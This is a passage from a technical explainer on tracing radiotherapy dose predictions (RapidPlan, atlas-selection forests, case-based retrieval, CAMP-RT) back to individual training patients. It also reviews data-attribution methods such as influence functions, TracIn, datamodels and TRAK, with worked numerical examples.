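Their most striking improvement was for the muscles that constrict the throat. For one test patient, an early model trained on 47 plans predicted a mean dose of 41.2 Gy, although the clinic's plan gave 19.2 Gy. The final model predicted 17.6 Gy. But the final model had many more training plans, so the improvement can't be attributed to outlier removal alone. Tracing would require measuring the effect of each outlier, which the researchers found impractical.

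Comparisons of successive models have a similar limitation. Nakamura and colleagues trained three prostate models on plans from three consecutive periods, each with more demanding goals than the last, and tested them on the same 30 patients. From the first model to the second, the share of training cases with a Cook's distance below 1 rose from 55% to 78% for the rectal wall, and the volume of rectal wall receiving at least 40 Gy fell from 47.3% to 45.7%. For the bladder wall, the share of such cases fell from 77% to 68%, but the volume receiving at least 40 Gy still fell, from 43.8% to 41.8%. So lower doses did not always come with fewer influential cases. Because each model had different patients as well as different plans, the comparison can't show which cases caused the difference in dose.

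Kang and colleagues trained three successive models on the same group of patients. They trained the first on 203 plans for cervical and endometrial cancer and used it to re-plan all 203 patients. They trained the second on the 150 new plans that gave lower mean doses to the bladder, rectum and bone marrow than the original plans. For the third, they added the other 53 patients, using for each organ whichever of a patient's two plans had spared it better. On 46 new patients, the mean rectal dose was 88.8% of the prescribed dose in the clinic's plans, and 83.1%, 81.9% and 80.3% in plans made with the first, second and third models, respectively.

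In that third model, one woman's bladder data could come from her original plan and her rectum data from the new one, so a useful trace has to identify the organ and the version of the plan as well as the patient.

### The same 83 patients, with different plans

Fogliata and colleagues show how much the version of the training plans matters. They trained one RapidPlan model on the hand-adjusted clinical plans of 83 patients with advanced head-and-neck cancer. They then re-planned all 83 patients with a fixed list of objectives and no individual adjustment, and trained a second model on those plans. Both models generated plans for the same 20 new patients.

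The two sets of training plans balanced the doses to different organs differently. The clinical plans had a lower mean dose to the larynx than the template plans (38.5 Gy against 50.2 Gy) but a higher mean dose to the mouth (44.1 Gy against 40.7 Gy). The new patients' plans differed in the same direction as the training plans for all six organs the researchers compared.

| Organ (dose measure) | Clinical training plans relative to template plans | New plans from the clinical model relative to the template model |
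|---|---|---|
| Brain stem (near-maximum) | −37% | −30% |
| Spinal cord (near-maximum) | −13% | −19% |
| Larynx (mean) | −23% | −14% |
| Parotid glands (mean) | −7% | −2% |
| Oral cavity (mean) | +8% | +1% |
| Thyroid (mean) | +4% | +1% |

A list of training patients would be identical for the two models, yet one led to a brain-stem dose 30% lower than the other. Since the patients and their anatomy were the same, the differences must come from the plans. Not all of the difference between the training sets was due to the planners' choices, because the clinical plans also came from an older optimiser and dose calculation. This is strong evidence that past treatments influence new ones, but it doesn't show how much any one plan mattered, because all 83 were changed together.

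### After the optimiser

The table also shows that the training doses influenced the new plans unevenly. For the mouth, an 8% difference in the training doses became a 1% difference in the new plans. One reason is that Fogliata and colleagues' models also gave the optimiser fixed priorities for several organs and fixed objectives for the targets.

When the researchers retrained the clinical model on plans it had helped to produce, the regression for the brain stem explained 90% of the variation in the training data, up from 61%. The near-maximum dose to the brain stem in new plans didn't improve, and if anything rose slightly. The researchers suggest that a separate objective for the maximum dose, with a fixed high priority, may have outweighed the better prediction.

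Errors can also shrink between the prediction and the finished plan. In Alpuche Aviles and colleagues' prostate tests, the model overestimated the volume of rectum receiving at least half of the organ's maximum dose by an average of 4 percentage points. The finished plans were still within 0.3 points of the clinic's own on the 40 Gy limit, because the objectives followed the lower edge of the predicted range rather than its middle.

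To trace a finished plan, a clinic would therefore have to refit the model without the past patient, run the optimiser again with the new objectives and compare the two dose distributions. It can do this if the whole process is automatic, but manual changes are harder to repeat. Tsai and colleagues used RapidPlan for 15 people who needed radiation to the brain and spine, and the unadjusted plans met 361 of 404 goals. After further work by the planners, the plans met all 404, and the share of the lungs receiving at least 5 Gy fell from 42.8% to 37.1%. No training case accounts for that fall, and nobody knows exactly what the planners would have done if they had started from slightly different objectives.

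### Someone else's model

UCSD made its prostate model freely available. In *A comparison of in-house and shared RapidPlan models for prostate radiation therapy*, Claridge Mackonis, Sykes and colleagues (2022) tested it at three Australian centres against models that two of the centres had built. The UCSD model produced the lowest rectal doses but didn't treat the target as the centres wanted. At one centre it met 82% of the goals for organs at risk and only 57% of those for the target. Editing its objectives changed neither figure, and none of the centres adopted the model.

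The researchers could partly explain the low rectal doses from summary figures, which showed that the UCSD training plans had lower mean rectal doses than the plans behind the other two models. But the UCSD model also contained extra, manually written objectives for the rectum, and the researchers didn't separate the two causes. They want shared models to come with the planning goals and beam arrangements of the training plans. Using a shared model also depends on how each hospital defines organs. In *Planning comparison of five automated treatment planning solutions*, one hospital had to merge several of its own contours before it could use another hospital's RapidPlan model.

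Such documentation helps a hospital choose a model, but it isn't enough to trace a recommendation. A physicist at the importing hospital can read in Varian's report that the bladder in plan 112 may distort the predictions. Without the case, she can't open the scan, correct a contour or refit the model to see whether her patient's predicted dose would change. If UCSD supplied a table of each plan's measurements and scores, however, she could calculate every past patient's weight in the new prediction and estimate the leave-one-out effects without the scans, because the regression uses nothing else.

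## Do systems that retrieve past patients solve the problem?

Retrieval systems solve only part of the problem. A regression uses all of its training cases for every prediction, whereas a retrieval system finds the few past patients who seem to match the new one best and predicts from their plans, so it can list them. A physicist with access to the records can then compare those plans with the new one. But in the atlas system with the most clinical testing, patients who never appear on the list also influenced which patients were selected for it.

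### One forest for each past patient

Chris McIntosh and Thomas Purdie developed that system at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, and it is now available in RayStation, a planning system from RaySearch Laboratories. Their paper *Voxel-Based Dose Prediction with Multi-Patient Atlas Selection for Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2016) describes how it works.

The program first describes every voxel of a scan with a set of numbers. Most come from 86 image filters, which measure the texture around the voxel at several scales. Four more give the distance and direction to the edge of the target.

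It then trains a separate random forest for each past patient. Each tree splits that patient's voxels using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a voxel is more than 2 cm from the target, until the voxels in each final group, or leaf, have similar doses. The forest in effect restates the patient's plan as rules about how much dose each kind of tissue received. For each voxel in a new scan, the forest returns a set of possible doses and their probabilities.

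A forest trained on one patient will be accurate for some new patients and not others. The program tests each forest on every other training patient by comparing its predicted dose with the dose in that patient's clinical plan. The 144 men in the prostate training set required 20,592 comparisons. The program then uses these comparisons to train a second forest for each past patient, which predicts how accurate the first will be on a new scan. The second forest's inputs are the differences, at each leaf, between the new patient's voxels and the past patient's. In rectal cancer, the selection came to depend on how close the small bowel was to the target and not on the outer shape of the body.

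For a new patient, the program ranks the past patients by predicted accuracy and uses the first forests of the top four, with equal weight. (The prostate model in RayStation uses five.)

In the last step, the program adjusts the predicted doses, because predicting each voxel separately can give doses that are individually plausible but together produce an unlikely DVH. It works out the typical distribution of dose in each organ and target among the best-matching past patients, then searches for the most probable dose map that fits that distribution.

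The program predicts the most probable dose instead of the average, so that one outlier can't lower the prediction. If five trees give 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, McIntosh and Purdie want the answer to be 1, not 0.8. So the four past patients can have equal weight without each accounting for a quarter of the predicted dose. A patient on the list can have no effect on the dose predicted for part of the organ if the other three point to a different dose there.

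The predicted dose still has to become a plan that a machine can deliver. *Fully Automated Treatment Planning for Head and Neck Radiotherapy* (McIntosh, Welch and colleagues, 2016) adds an optimiser that imitates the predicted dose voxel by voxel, with the same settings for every patient. The whole process took 12 to 13 minutes and needed no planner. A developer can repeat every step, so the result is easier to trace than a RapidPlan plan that somebody has adjusted by hand.

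### How much does choosing patients help?

McIntosh and Purdie tested the method on six treatment sites, with 633 patients for training and 113 for testing. They measured error as the average gap between the predicted and clinical DVHs, in percentage points, and compared the method with a forest that didn't select atlases.

| Site | No selection | Selection only | Selection and final adjustment |
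|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cavity | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Whole breast | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| Brain | 5.09 | 5.35 | 5.11 |
| Prostate | 4.07 | 3.21 | 2.13 |
| Lung | 1.27 | 1.62 | 1.33 |
| Rectum | 3.29 | 3.09 | 1.46 |
| Average | 2.71 | 2.57 | 1.91 |

Selection alone lowered the average error by 0.14 points but raised the error at three of the six sites. The final adjustment lowered the average by another 0.66. The paper's abstract presents the drop from 4.07 to 2.13 for the prostate as the benefit of atlas selection, but that figure includes the adjustment. The adjustment also uses the chosen patients' plans, so selection may account for some of the further improvement. This test can't show how much, because it had no version with the adjustment but without selection. The full method was clearly better than no selection for whole breast, prostate and rectum, and the differences at the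 other three sites were within the range of chance.

The researchers explain that the dose for lung and breast cavity depends mostly on distance from the target. Almost any past patient would then give a similar prediction, so the program's selection of these four means little.

The brain results are more worrying for anyone who wants to use the list as precedents. When the researchers tried every past patient's forest on every test patient, the best choices would have given an error of about 3.65, compared with 5.35 for the program's own choices. The database held better precedents that the second forests failed to find. A clinician who saw the chosen brain patients would know whose plans the program had used, but she couldn't assume that those patients were the closest matches to hers.

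### The trial at Princess Margaret

The method's main clinical test was in prostate cancer, with a model trained on 99 of the hospital's own patients. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) asked the treating physicians to compare a machine plan with a human plan for each of 100 men, without knowing which was which. Fifty of the men had already been treated, so the choice did not affect their treatment. The other 50 received the plan their physician chose.

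The physicians rated 89% of the machine plans acceptable and preferred them to the human plans in 72% of cases. Median planning time fell from 118 to 47 hours. Acceptability was similar in the exercise (92%) and when the physicians' choice determined the treatment (86%), but the share of men for whom they chose the machine plan fell from 83% to 61%.

The physicians didn't know which plans came from the machine, so open distrust of computers can't easily explain the fall. In a passage Ridley quotes in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, the researchers attribute it mainly to a change in the physicians' perception and preferences. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, Purdie told Borfitz (2021) that when two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before.

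None of this tested traceability. The physicians judged finished plans against standard criteria, and Purdie considered it a strength that the plans looked familiar to them, saying "we're giving them the results they are used to seeing". A list of the chosen past patients would also have revealed which plan was the machine's. The trial is good evidence that the plans were fit to use, and the hospital later used the model for most of its prostate patients, according to UHN (2021), the hospital network that runs the centre. (McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch.) But the trial provides no evidence on whether a physician who saw the five atlases would have chosen differently, or better.

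### The same anatomy, a different list

If the list reflected anatomy alone, two images of the same anatomy should produce the same list. In *Domain Adaptation of Automated Treatment Planning from Computed Tomography to Magnetic Resonance* (2022), Khalifa, Winter and colleagues ran the 99-patient prostate model on 55 new men. The model's training scans were all CT, but these men had both CT and magnetic resonance (MR) images. The researchers also made a third, blank image of each man by keeping the contours from the MR image and setting every voxel in the body to the same brightness.

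The MR and blank images had identical contours, yet the model sometimes selected different past patients for them. The brightness of the new patient's image can therefore affect whether the model selects a particular past patient. The plans were still fairly good, meeting 96.3% of the clinic's criteria with CT, 93.1% with MR and 93.3% with the blank images.

But the bladder got a higher dose with MR. The dose that 30% of the bladder wall reached or exceeded was 5.19 Gy higher at the median than with CT. Using regressions, Khalifa and colleagues attributed 0.51 Gy of this difference to changes in anatomy between the two scans, 1.80 Gy to a poorer match between the men and their chosen atlases, and 2.88 Gy to the type of image. The last figure is what was left over, so it also includes anything the regressions missed.

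The 1.80 Gy comes closest to tracing a dose to the training set, but it points to a gap in the set, not to any one patient. In some of the new men, more than 21% of the bladder wall overlapped the target. None of the 99 training patients had that much overlap, so the model used men with easier anatomy.

The researchers propose using atlas selection for quality assurance. Each chosen atlas has a distance based on its predicted accuracy, and these distances were larger with MR and blank images than with CT. Khalifa and colleagues report that the distances also responded to input changes in earlier studies, one of which tested the model with changed contouring. Even without a complete trace, a physicist could treat large distances as a warning and check whether the new patient's organ overlap and predicted dose are far from those of the chosen atlases.

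Khalifa and colleagues don't say how large a distance should stop a plan. Also, because the program learned the distance measure from CT scans, a large distance alone doesn't show whether the anatomy is unusual, the image is unfamiliar or both.

Retraining the model on MR plans avoids the problem of unfamiliar images. Khalifa, Winter and colleagues trained a new version on the MR plans of 46 men and used it to re-plan all 266 treatment sessions of another 38 (*Machine learning automated treatment planning for online magnetic resonance guided adaptive radiotherapy*, 2024). Compared with the plans the clinic had used, the new plans lowered the minimum dose to the most heavily irradiated 40% of the bladder by an average of 4.6 Gy. The model planned each session from that day's anatomy, so each of a man's seven sessions could have a different list of atlases.

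### The patients who are not on the list

In the 2022 study, the program only ever chose 49 of the 99 training patients to supply dose to a new plan. The other 50 still helped determine which patients were chosen, because the program had tested every past patient's forest on all the other patients, including those 50, and trained the second forests on the scores.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a clinic predicts a new patient's mean bladder dose by copying the dose of the most similar past patient. It can judge similarity by the volume of bladder near the target or by the volume of the whole bladder. To choose, it uses each measure to predict the dose of each of its five past patients from the other four, and keeps the measure with the smaller average error.

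| Past patient | Bladder near target (cm³) | Whole bladder (cm³) | Mean bladder dose (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| B | 45 | 300 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 210 | 29 |
| D | 15 | 310 | 30 |
| E | 60 | 150 | 42 |

With all five patients, the average error is 8.8 Gy when the dose is predicted from the volume near the target and 12.0 Gy when it is predicted from the whole bladder, so the clinic uses the volume near the target. The new patient has 8 cm³ near the target and a whole bladder of 295 cm³. His closest match is A, and the predicted dose is 20 Gy.

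Removing E changes the average errors to 10.5 and 9.5 Gy, so the clinic switches to the whole bladder. The closest match is then B, and the prediction doubles to 40 Gy. E's leave-one-out effect is therefore +20 Gy, even though he was the least similar patient on both measures and would never have been on the new patient's list.

I chose these numbers to make the effect large. Removing one unlisted patient would usually have a much smaller effect with 99 patients and a learned measure that changes gradually instead of switching between two options. But the list doesn't show how large the effect is, so it has to be measured.

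A developer could measure a past patient's effect by removing that patient and refitting only the second forests. The first forests are independent of one another, so the remaining ones would not change. Random forests train on random samples, though, so the developer would have to repeat the fitting several times, or hold the random choices fixed, to separate the patient's effect from training randomness. A hospital that buys the finished model may not be able to do this because it may not have the original cases, which the model, like RapidPlan, doesn't need to make predictions.

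### Case-based reasoning

If the measure of similarity is fixed, past patients who are not on the retrieved list cannot affect the ranking. Case-based reasoning, an older approach from AI research, can use a fixed measure. It retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises that solution to fit the new problem, and retains the result for next time.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Case-Based Reasoning for Radiation Therapy Knowledge Modeling*, used case-based reasoning at Duke University as a backup for a regression. They trained the regression on 80 men treated to the prostate alone and only five treated to the prostate and pelvic lymph nodes. For each new lymph-node patient, they calculated leverage, a measure of how unusual he was compared with those five. If his leverage was higher than that of all five, they predicted from the most similar of the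 five instead of using the regression. They judged similarity by three features of the lymph-node target: its length, the distance between its left and right branches, and whether the branches joined. Software then warped the earlier patient's dose to fit the new patient's anatomy.

Of 20 test patients, 13 needed the backup for the bladder, the rectum or both. The backup's squared error for the bladder was less than half the regression's (0.174 against 0.459). For the rectum, the backup's error was 0.103 against the regression's 0.150, a difference that could be due to chance. The trace for these patients is simple because it leads to one named man, picked by three measurements that a physicist can check with a ruler on the scan.

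The researchers intend the atlas to be temporary. Once the clinic has about 20 lymph-node cases, a regression can replace it. They note that a regression is easy to send to another hospital because it needs only its fitted coefficients. The atlas is harder to share because it has to include its patients' images, contours and doses, which are also the data that make it traceable.

Many case-based systems learn some of their steps from patients other than the one they retrieve. *Operational research techniques applied throughout cancer care services*, a review of cancer-care planning, describes a system for planning radioactive iodine treatment of thyroid cancer. The system copies the dose of the most similar past patient, but its developers tuned the importance of age, diagnosis and tumour size until it reproduced past doses as closely as possible. Every patient used in that tuning therefore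 influenced which patients count as similar. *The clinical implications and interpretability of computational medical imaging (radiomics)* describes a system for brain tumours that uses learning to revise the retrieved plan. A neural network and a simpler statistical classifier learned from past patients how differences between cases should change the number and angles of the beams. Users can see which patient the system retrieved, but not which patients influenced the changes to that patient's plan.

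### Tools that show planners similar patients

CAMP-RT, a research tool for head-and-neck cancer, shows which past patients were used in a prediction and how much each one contributed. Wentzel, Hanula and colleagues describe it in *Cohort-based T-SSIM Visual Computing for Radiation Therapy Prediction and Exploration*. The tool calculates how similar patients are from their organ volumes and the distances from the tumour to 45 organs. It then predicts the dose to each organ by averaging the doses of the most similar patients, weighted by similarity. For example, if two matches had similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 and parotid doses of 20 and 30 Gy, the predicted parotid dose would be (0.9 × 20 + 0.6 × 30) ÷ 1.5 = 24 Gy.

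This helped the team find a bad match. One patient's predicted dose was wrong mainly on the left side of the head. Among his matches, the team found a patient with a tumour in nearly the same place whose plan had given almost no dose to that side. Their radiation oncologist suggested that something outside the formula, such as an earlier lymph-node biopsy, might explain the difference. The four experts in this evaluation were co-authors who knew the tool well, so an ordinary planner might not have spotted the bad match. The team also found that the formula had rated two patients as very similar even though their records placed their eyes near the base of the throat.

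Across 165 patients, the average error was 6.15 Gy, compared with 7.48 Gy for predicting the average of all patients. The error fell to 4.71 Gy when the researchers matched patients only within four groups, based on types of plan they had noticed in the data. A new patient doesn't have a plan yet, so somebody would have to judge which group the patient belongs in, and the error in practice may be higher than 4.71 Gy.

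*Knowledge-based radiation therapy treatment planning decision support system* (Benedick, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool that searches 390 head-and-neck cases and lists the ten most similar to a new patient, without making a prediction. The planner can scroll through the old and new scans side by side, download a case and use its plan as a reference when choosing beams. To measure similarity, the tool compares how far each organ's voxels lie from the tumour and where the tumour lies relative to the organ's centre, giving every organ equal weight.

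Here the planner makes the recommendation, so there is no model output to trace. Removing an old case from the database takes it off the list and leaves the rest of the ranking the same, unless the removal changes how the program scales the scores. The drawback is that the similarity measure is crude and counts the thyroid as much as the spinal cord. Benedick and colleagues are working on versions that learn from dose similarity how much each organ should matter. Those may well find better matches, but patients who aren't on the list would again influence the ranking.

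The researchers have not yet studied how the tool affects planning, so its value to clinics is unknown. Whether seeing past cases helps clinicians at all is a separate question. Of the 390 cases, 71 would be of limited use as references because they are listed with only a scan and contours, so there is no past dose to look at.

Using a fixed measure of similarity doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In 2016, McIntosh and Purdie tested a simple method that copied DVHs from the patients whose organs lay at the most similar distances from the target. For prostate cancer, its error was 2.53, compared with 2.13 for their full method, a difference that could be due to chance. For rectal cancer, its error was 4.34, compared with 1.46. A clinic that treats mainly prostate cancer might reasonably choose the simpler measure so that it can fully explain the list of patients retrieved.

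### Language models that cite their sources

Language models can also use retrieved material, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds relevant passages in guidelines or patient records and adds them to the clinician's question. The model then writes an answer that cites them.

Suppose the oncologist from the first example asks such a system how long her prostate patient should have hormone therapy. The system recommends six months and cites a passage from a guideline. She can open the guideline and check whether it recommends six months for men at his level of risk. This check is useful, and a dose prediction has no close equivalent.

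But the citation identifies only a source the model was given for this answer, not the training text that set its parameters. Those parameters determine how the model interprets "intermediate risk", which of two conflicting passages it follows, and what it fills in where the guideline gives no advice. The model might also have recommended six months without the guideline, because the same advice appeared many times in its training text.

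The oncologist, or whoever runs the system, can test whether a retrieved passage mattered by deleting it and asking again several times, since the answers can vary. This takes minutes and requires no retraining. If the recommendation changes, the passage mattered. If it stays the same, the passage may have been redundant, like one of the two copies of the 100 cm³ patient, and another passage or the training may have been enough to produce the recommendation. Removing a document from the training text and retraining takes far more computation, so for large language models researchers mostly estimate a document's influence instead.

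The same distinction applies when the system retrieves patients' records. The retrieved record of a patient who finished treatment last week can determine the answer, even though the model was never trained on it. The citations will not include a patient whose notes were in the training text years ago, though those notes may have affected how the model has processed every record since.

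## How can a neural network's output be linked to training patients?

Analysts can only estimate which patients influenced a neural network's output, because nothing in the trained network corresponds to a single patient. They either use gradients, which measure how the output would change with small changes in the network's parameters, or retrain the network many times on different sets of patients. Researchers developed these methods on photographs and text and have since tried a few of them on medical data. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to trace a predicted radiation dose to training patients.

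### Why the network has no entry for each patient

Training adjusts the same parameters for every case. Torda, Ciardiello and colleagues (2024), in *Influence based explainability of brain tumors segmentation in multimodal Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, trained a network to outline brain tumours, using ten image slices from each of 207 patients. Batches of ten slices and 30 passes through the data give about 6,200 updates. The network processed a slice from each patient 300 times, and each time the slice could change every parameter. Dose-prediction networks learn the same way.

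A made-up model with one parameter shows why nobody can simply subtract a patient's contributions afterwards. The parameter, the mean rectal dose predicted for everyone, starts at 30 Gy. For each training case, the program moves the prediction halfway towards the dose that patient received. Patient A received 20 Gy and patient B received 40 Gy. If A comes first, the prediction falls to 25 Gy and then rises to 32.5 Gy. If B comes first, it rises to 35 Gy and then falls to 27.5 Gy.

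So A lowers the prediction by 5 or 7.5 Gy, depending on the order. Adding A's 5 Gy back to the first result would give 37.5 Gy, but a model trained on B alone predicts 35 Gy. B raised the prediction more in the first run because A had already moved the parameter away from B's dose. A real network trains on each patient many times, and the effect each time depends on how all the other patients have changed the parameters by then.

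### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted influence functions from statistics to modern machine learning. The calculation starts from the trained model and estimates what its parameters would be if the developers removed one training case.

The gradient of a training case, *g*(case), has one number for each parameter, which is the rate at which the model's loss on that patient rises as that parameter increases. When the total loss is at its minimum, the gradients of all the cases add up to zero. Removing one case leaves a total of −*g*(case), so the parameters must change to reach the new minimum.

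How far they move depends on the Hessian, *H*, a square table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. If the parameters shift by δ, the total gradient changes by about *H*δ. It returns to zero when *H*δ = *g*(case), which gives

δ ≈ *H*⁻¹ *g*(case)

The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, converts the removed patient's gradient into a change in the model's parameters. Koh and Liang interpret it as the resistance of the other training cases to that removal. If many other patients constrain a parameter, removing one of them changes it very little.

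The gradient for the new patient, *g*(new), gives the rate at which his predicted dose changes with each parameter. Multiplying it by the shift, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives

estimated leave-one-out effect = *g*(new) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(case)

Koh and Liang mainly estimate a training example's effect on the model's loss for a new case. The version here estimates the effect on the predicted dose instead, because a new patient has no plan yet to compute the loss against.

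### The five patients again

The line fitted to the five bladder patients has only two parameters, an intercept and a slope. With half the squared error as the loss, the calculation for the 100 cm³ patient is

*g*(case) = 1.04 × (1, 100)

*g*(new) = (1, 60)

*H* = a table with rows (5, 200) and (200, 13,000)

*H*⁻¹ *g*(case) = (−0.29, 0.0125)

estimated effect = −0.29 + 60 × 0.0125 = +0.46 Gy

Here 1.04 Gy is the gap between his fitted and actual doses. The same calculation gives −0.68 Gy for the 40 cm³ patient. The true effect for this ordinary patient is −0.85 Gy, so the estimate is 20% too small. For the unusual patient, the true effect is +5.72 Gy, more than 12 times the estimate.

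The influence function describes what happens when the developers reduce a case's weight very slightly, and it assumes that the effect keeps growing at the same rate until the case is gone. For the 100 cm³ patient, most of the change comes at the end:

| Share of his weight removed | Estimated change (Gy) | Actual change (Gy) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 50% | +0.23 | +0.42 |
| 90% | +0.41 | +2.39 |
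| 100% | +0.46 | +5.72 |

The estimate is wrong because it uses a Hessian that still includes the removed patient. The squared differences in bladder volume add up to 5,000 with him and only 500 without him, so removing him makes the slope ten times as sensitive to the data. The formula predicts that the slope will rise from 0.324 to 0.336 Gy per cm³, but it rises to 0.48.

Koh and Liang also give a formula for changing a record, which uses the difference between the gradients of the old and new records. For the 5 Gy cut in this man's bladder dose considered earlier, it gives the exact answer, a fall of 2.2 Gy, because changing his dose doesn't change his bladder volume, so the Hessian stays the same. The method can therefore be exact for correcting a patient's dose but badly wrong for removing him.

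### Rescaling for unusual patients

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) replaces the full Hessian with the Hessian of the cases that remain after the patient is removed. For linear regression and some related models, this means dividing the ordinary estimate by 1 − leverage. The 100 cm³ patient's estimate becomes 0.4576 ÷ 0.08 = 5.72 Gy, and the 40 cm³ patient's becomes −0.68 ÷ 0.80 = −0.85 Gy. Both estimates are exact, and the method needs little extra computation.

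The researchers tested the method on logistic regressions that classified images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training cases. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of removing these cases, while the rescaled ones estimated it closely. The difference was largest when the model had many parameters for each training case. Dose-prediction networks often have millions of parameters and a few hundred patients, so the correction would seem especially important for them. But a deep network has no equally simple rescaling factor, and the tests used neural networks only to prepare inputs for the regressions.

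Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, because the method still adds up individual scores to estimate the effect of a group. For the two copies of the 100 cm³ patient, it still gives 0.48 Gy instead of 5.96 Gy. Rubinstein and Hopkins's accuracy guarantee assumes that different cases affect the parameters in largely separate ways, which isn't true of identical patients.

### From a fitted line to a network

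A network's Hessian is too large to write down. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Wang, Li and colleagues adapted to radiotherapy, it would have about 1.7 quintillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using a program that can multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers with roughly as much computation as a gradient takes. Repeating this multiplication lets the program approximate *H*⁻¹ *g*(new). It does this once for each new patient, then multiplies the result by every training case's gradient.

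A common version of this procedure often needs thousands of repetitions (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). An alternative called EK-FAC approximates the Hessian with much smaller tables for each layer of the network. Developers can calculate these tables once and reuse them for later patients.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Developers often stop training earlier, and a network's loss is usually flat or curves downwards in some directions. Analysts therefore use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never curves downwards, and add a small constant to its diagonal so that it can be inverted. The scores then depend partly on this constant.

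Gao and colleagues used absolute error as their basic loss, which creates another difficulty. Plotted against the predicted dose, absolute error forms two straight lines that meet at the actual dose. The Gauss-Newton approximation relies on the loss having curvature, and straight lines have none. An analyst would have to substitute a smoother loss, and the trace would then describe a slightly different model.

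*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) objects more broadly that influence functions use only the final parameters and ignore how training reached them. This matters for models trained in stages, such as the network that Wang, Li and colleagues adapted. An influence function for the prostate stage alone would miss whatever the lung patients had contributed earlier.

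### Adding up the pushes during training

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Each time the program uses a training case, the update changes the output for the new patient, and TracIn adds up these changes for each training case. In the one-parameter model with A first, A contributes −5 Gy and B contributes +7.5 Gy, which together account for the whole change from 30 to 32.5 Gy.

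These contributions differ from leave-one-out effects. Removing A would raise the prediction from 32.5 to 35 Gy, a change of 2.5 Gy, not 5. TracIn divides up what happened in one training run and doesn't estimate what would have happened without a patient. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when the training set contains copies or near-copies of the same case. Removing one copy may change nothing, but TracIn still assigns a contribution to each.

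Tracking the new patient through every update isn't practical, because he usually arrives after training has finished. Developers can instead use checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

contribution to predicted dose ≈ −(sum over checkpoints of step size × *g*(new) · *g*(case))

The product is large when the two patients' gradients involve the same parameters in the same direction. Garima and colleagues apply the method to the error on the new case and drop the minus sign, so a positive score means the training case reduced the error. They call such cases proponents, and cases that increased the error opponents.

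The choice of checkpoints affects the scores. Garima and colleagues recommend saving them while the loss is falling steadily, because gradients late in training are tiny. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. But Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a benefit of using checkpoints, which is that two identical patients get the same score. With a complete record of training, their scores would almost certainly differ because the program used them at different moments.

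Garima and colleagues also tried TracIn on a network that predicts house prices in California. Like a dose, a price is a number on a continuous scale. They liken the most influential houses to the recent sales of similar homes that people use to value a property. For Palo Alto, which is expensive, the proponents were elsewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area and as far away as Los Angeles. One influential house was on Santa Catalina Island, which is also expensive. An influential past patient could likewise have a scan that looks nothing like the new patient's.

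### Retraining on random subsets

Datamodels score training cases without gradients. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on many random subsets of the training cases and recorded each network's output for a new case. They then fitted a regression that predicts this output using only which training cases were in the subset, and took each training case's coefficient as its score.

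A simplified version uses the five bladder patients. Fitting a line to each of the ten possible trios gives ten predictions for the new patient. The predictions average 37.9 Gy for the six trios that include the 100 cm³ patient and 43.4 Gy for the four that don't. This difference of 5.5 Gy is close to his leave-one-out effect of 5.72 Gy, whereas the influence function gave 0.46 Gy.

The method takes a lot of computing time for networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on half of a standard set of 50,000 small photographs. This was feasible because each network took only 17 seconds to train on one processor. If a dose-prediction network took a day, 300,000 runs would take one machine more than 800 years. A clinic with 200 training patients would probably need far fewer runs, since it would have only 200 coefficients to estimate, but even 1,000 runs would take almost three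 years. The clinic could then use the same networks to trace the prediction for any new patient.

The results suggest that a prediction can depend on a small part of a large training set. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the total) was enough to make the networks' answer wrong.

But a datamodel describes the typical network that a training method produces, not the particular network a clinic uses. If two networks trained on the same patients predict rectal doses 2 Gy apart because their starting values differed, no training patient can account for that difference.

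### TRAK

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tried to match the quality of datamodels' scores using far fewer networks. Their method treats a trained network as a regression. This works because the network's output changes roughly linearly with small changes in its parameters, so each case's gradient can serve as the regression's inputs in place of measurements such as the volume of bladder near the target.

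That regression would have as many inputs as the network has parameters. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers, which makes it much shorter while nearly preserving how well it agrees with the other gradients. It then scores the training cases with a formula similar to the one for removing a bladder patient. Park and colleagues combine the results from several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the cases, and set the smallest scores to zero. Random subsets help with duplicates because some networks will have trained on only one copy.

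On image classification and language tasks, TRAK predicted the effect of changing the training set about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. The next section compares such predictions, including those of a newer method in *MAGIC* (2025), with the results of actual retraining.

TRAK leaves out the division by 1 − leverage, which may be riskier for planning models. Park and colleagues dropped it because it made little difference in their experiments, which used large training sets. For the 100 cm³ patient, that division raises the figure from 0.46 to 5.72 Gy. A network trained on a few hundred plans, some of them for very unusual patients, could be closer to the bladder example than to a collection of 50,000 photographs.

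### What the developers have to keep

All four methods need the training cases themselves. They differ in what else the developers must keep and in how much computation they require.

| Method | Needed besides the training cases | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Final parameters | One inverse-Hessian calculation per new patient and one gradient per training case |
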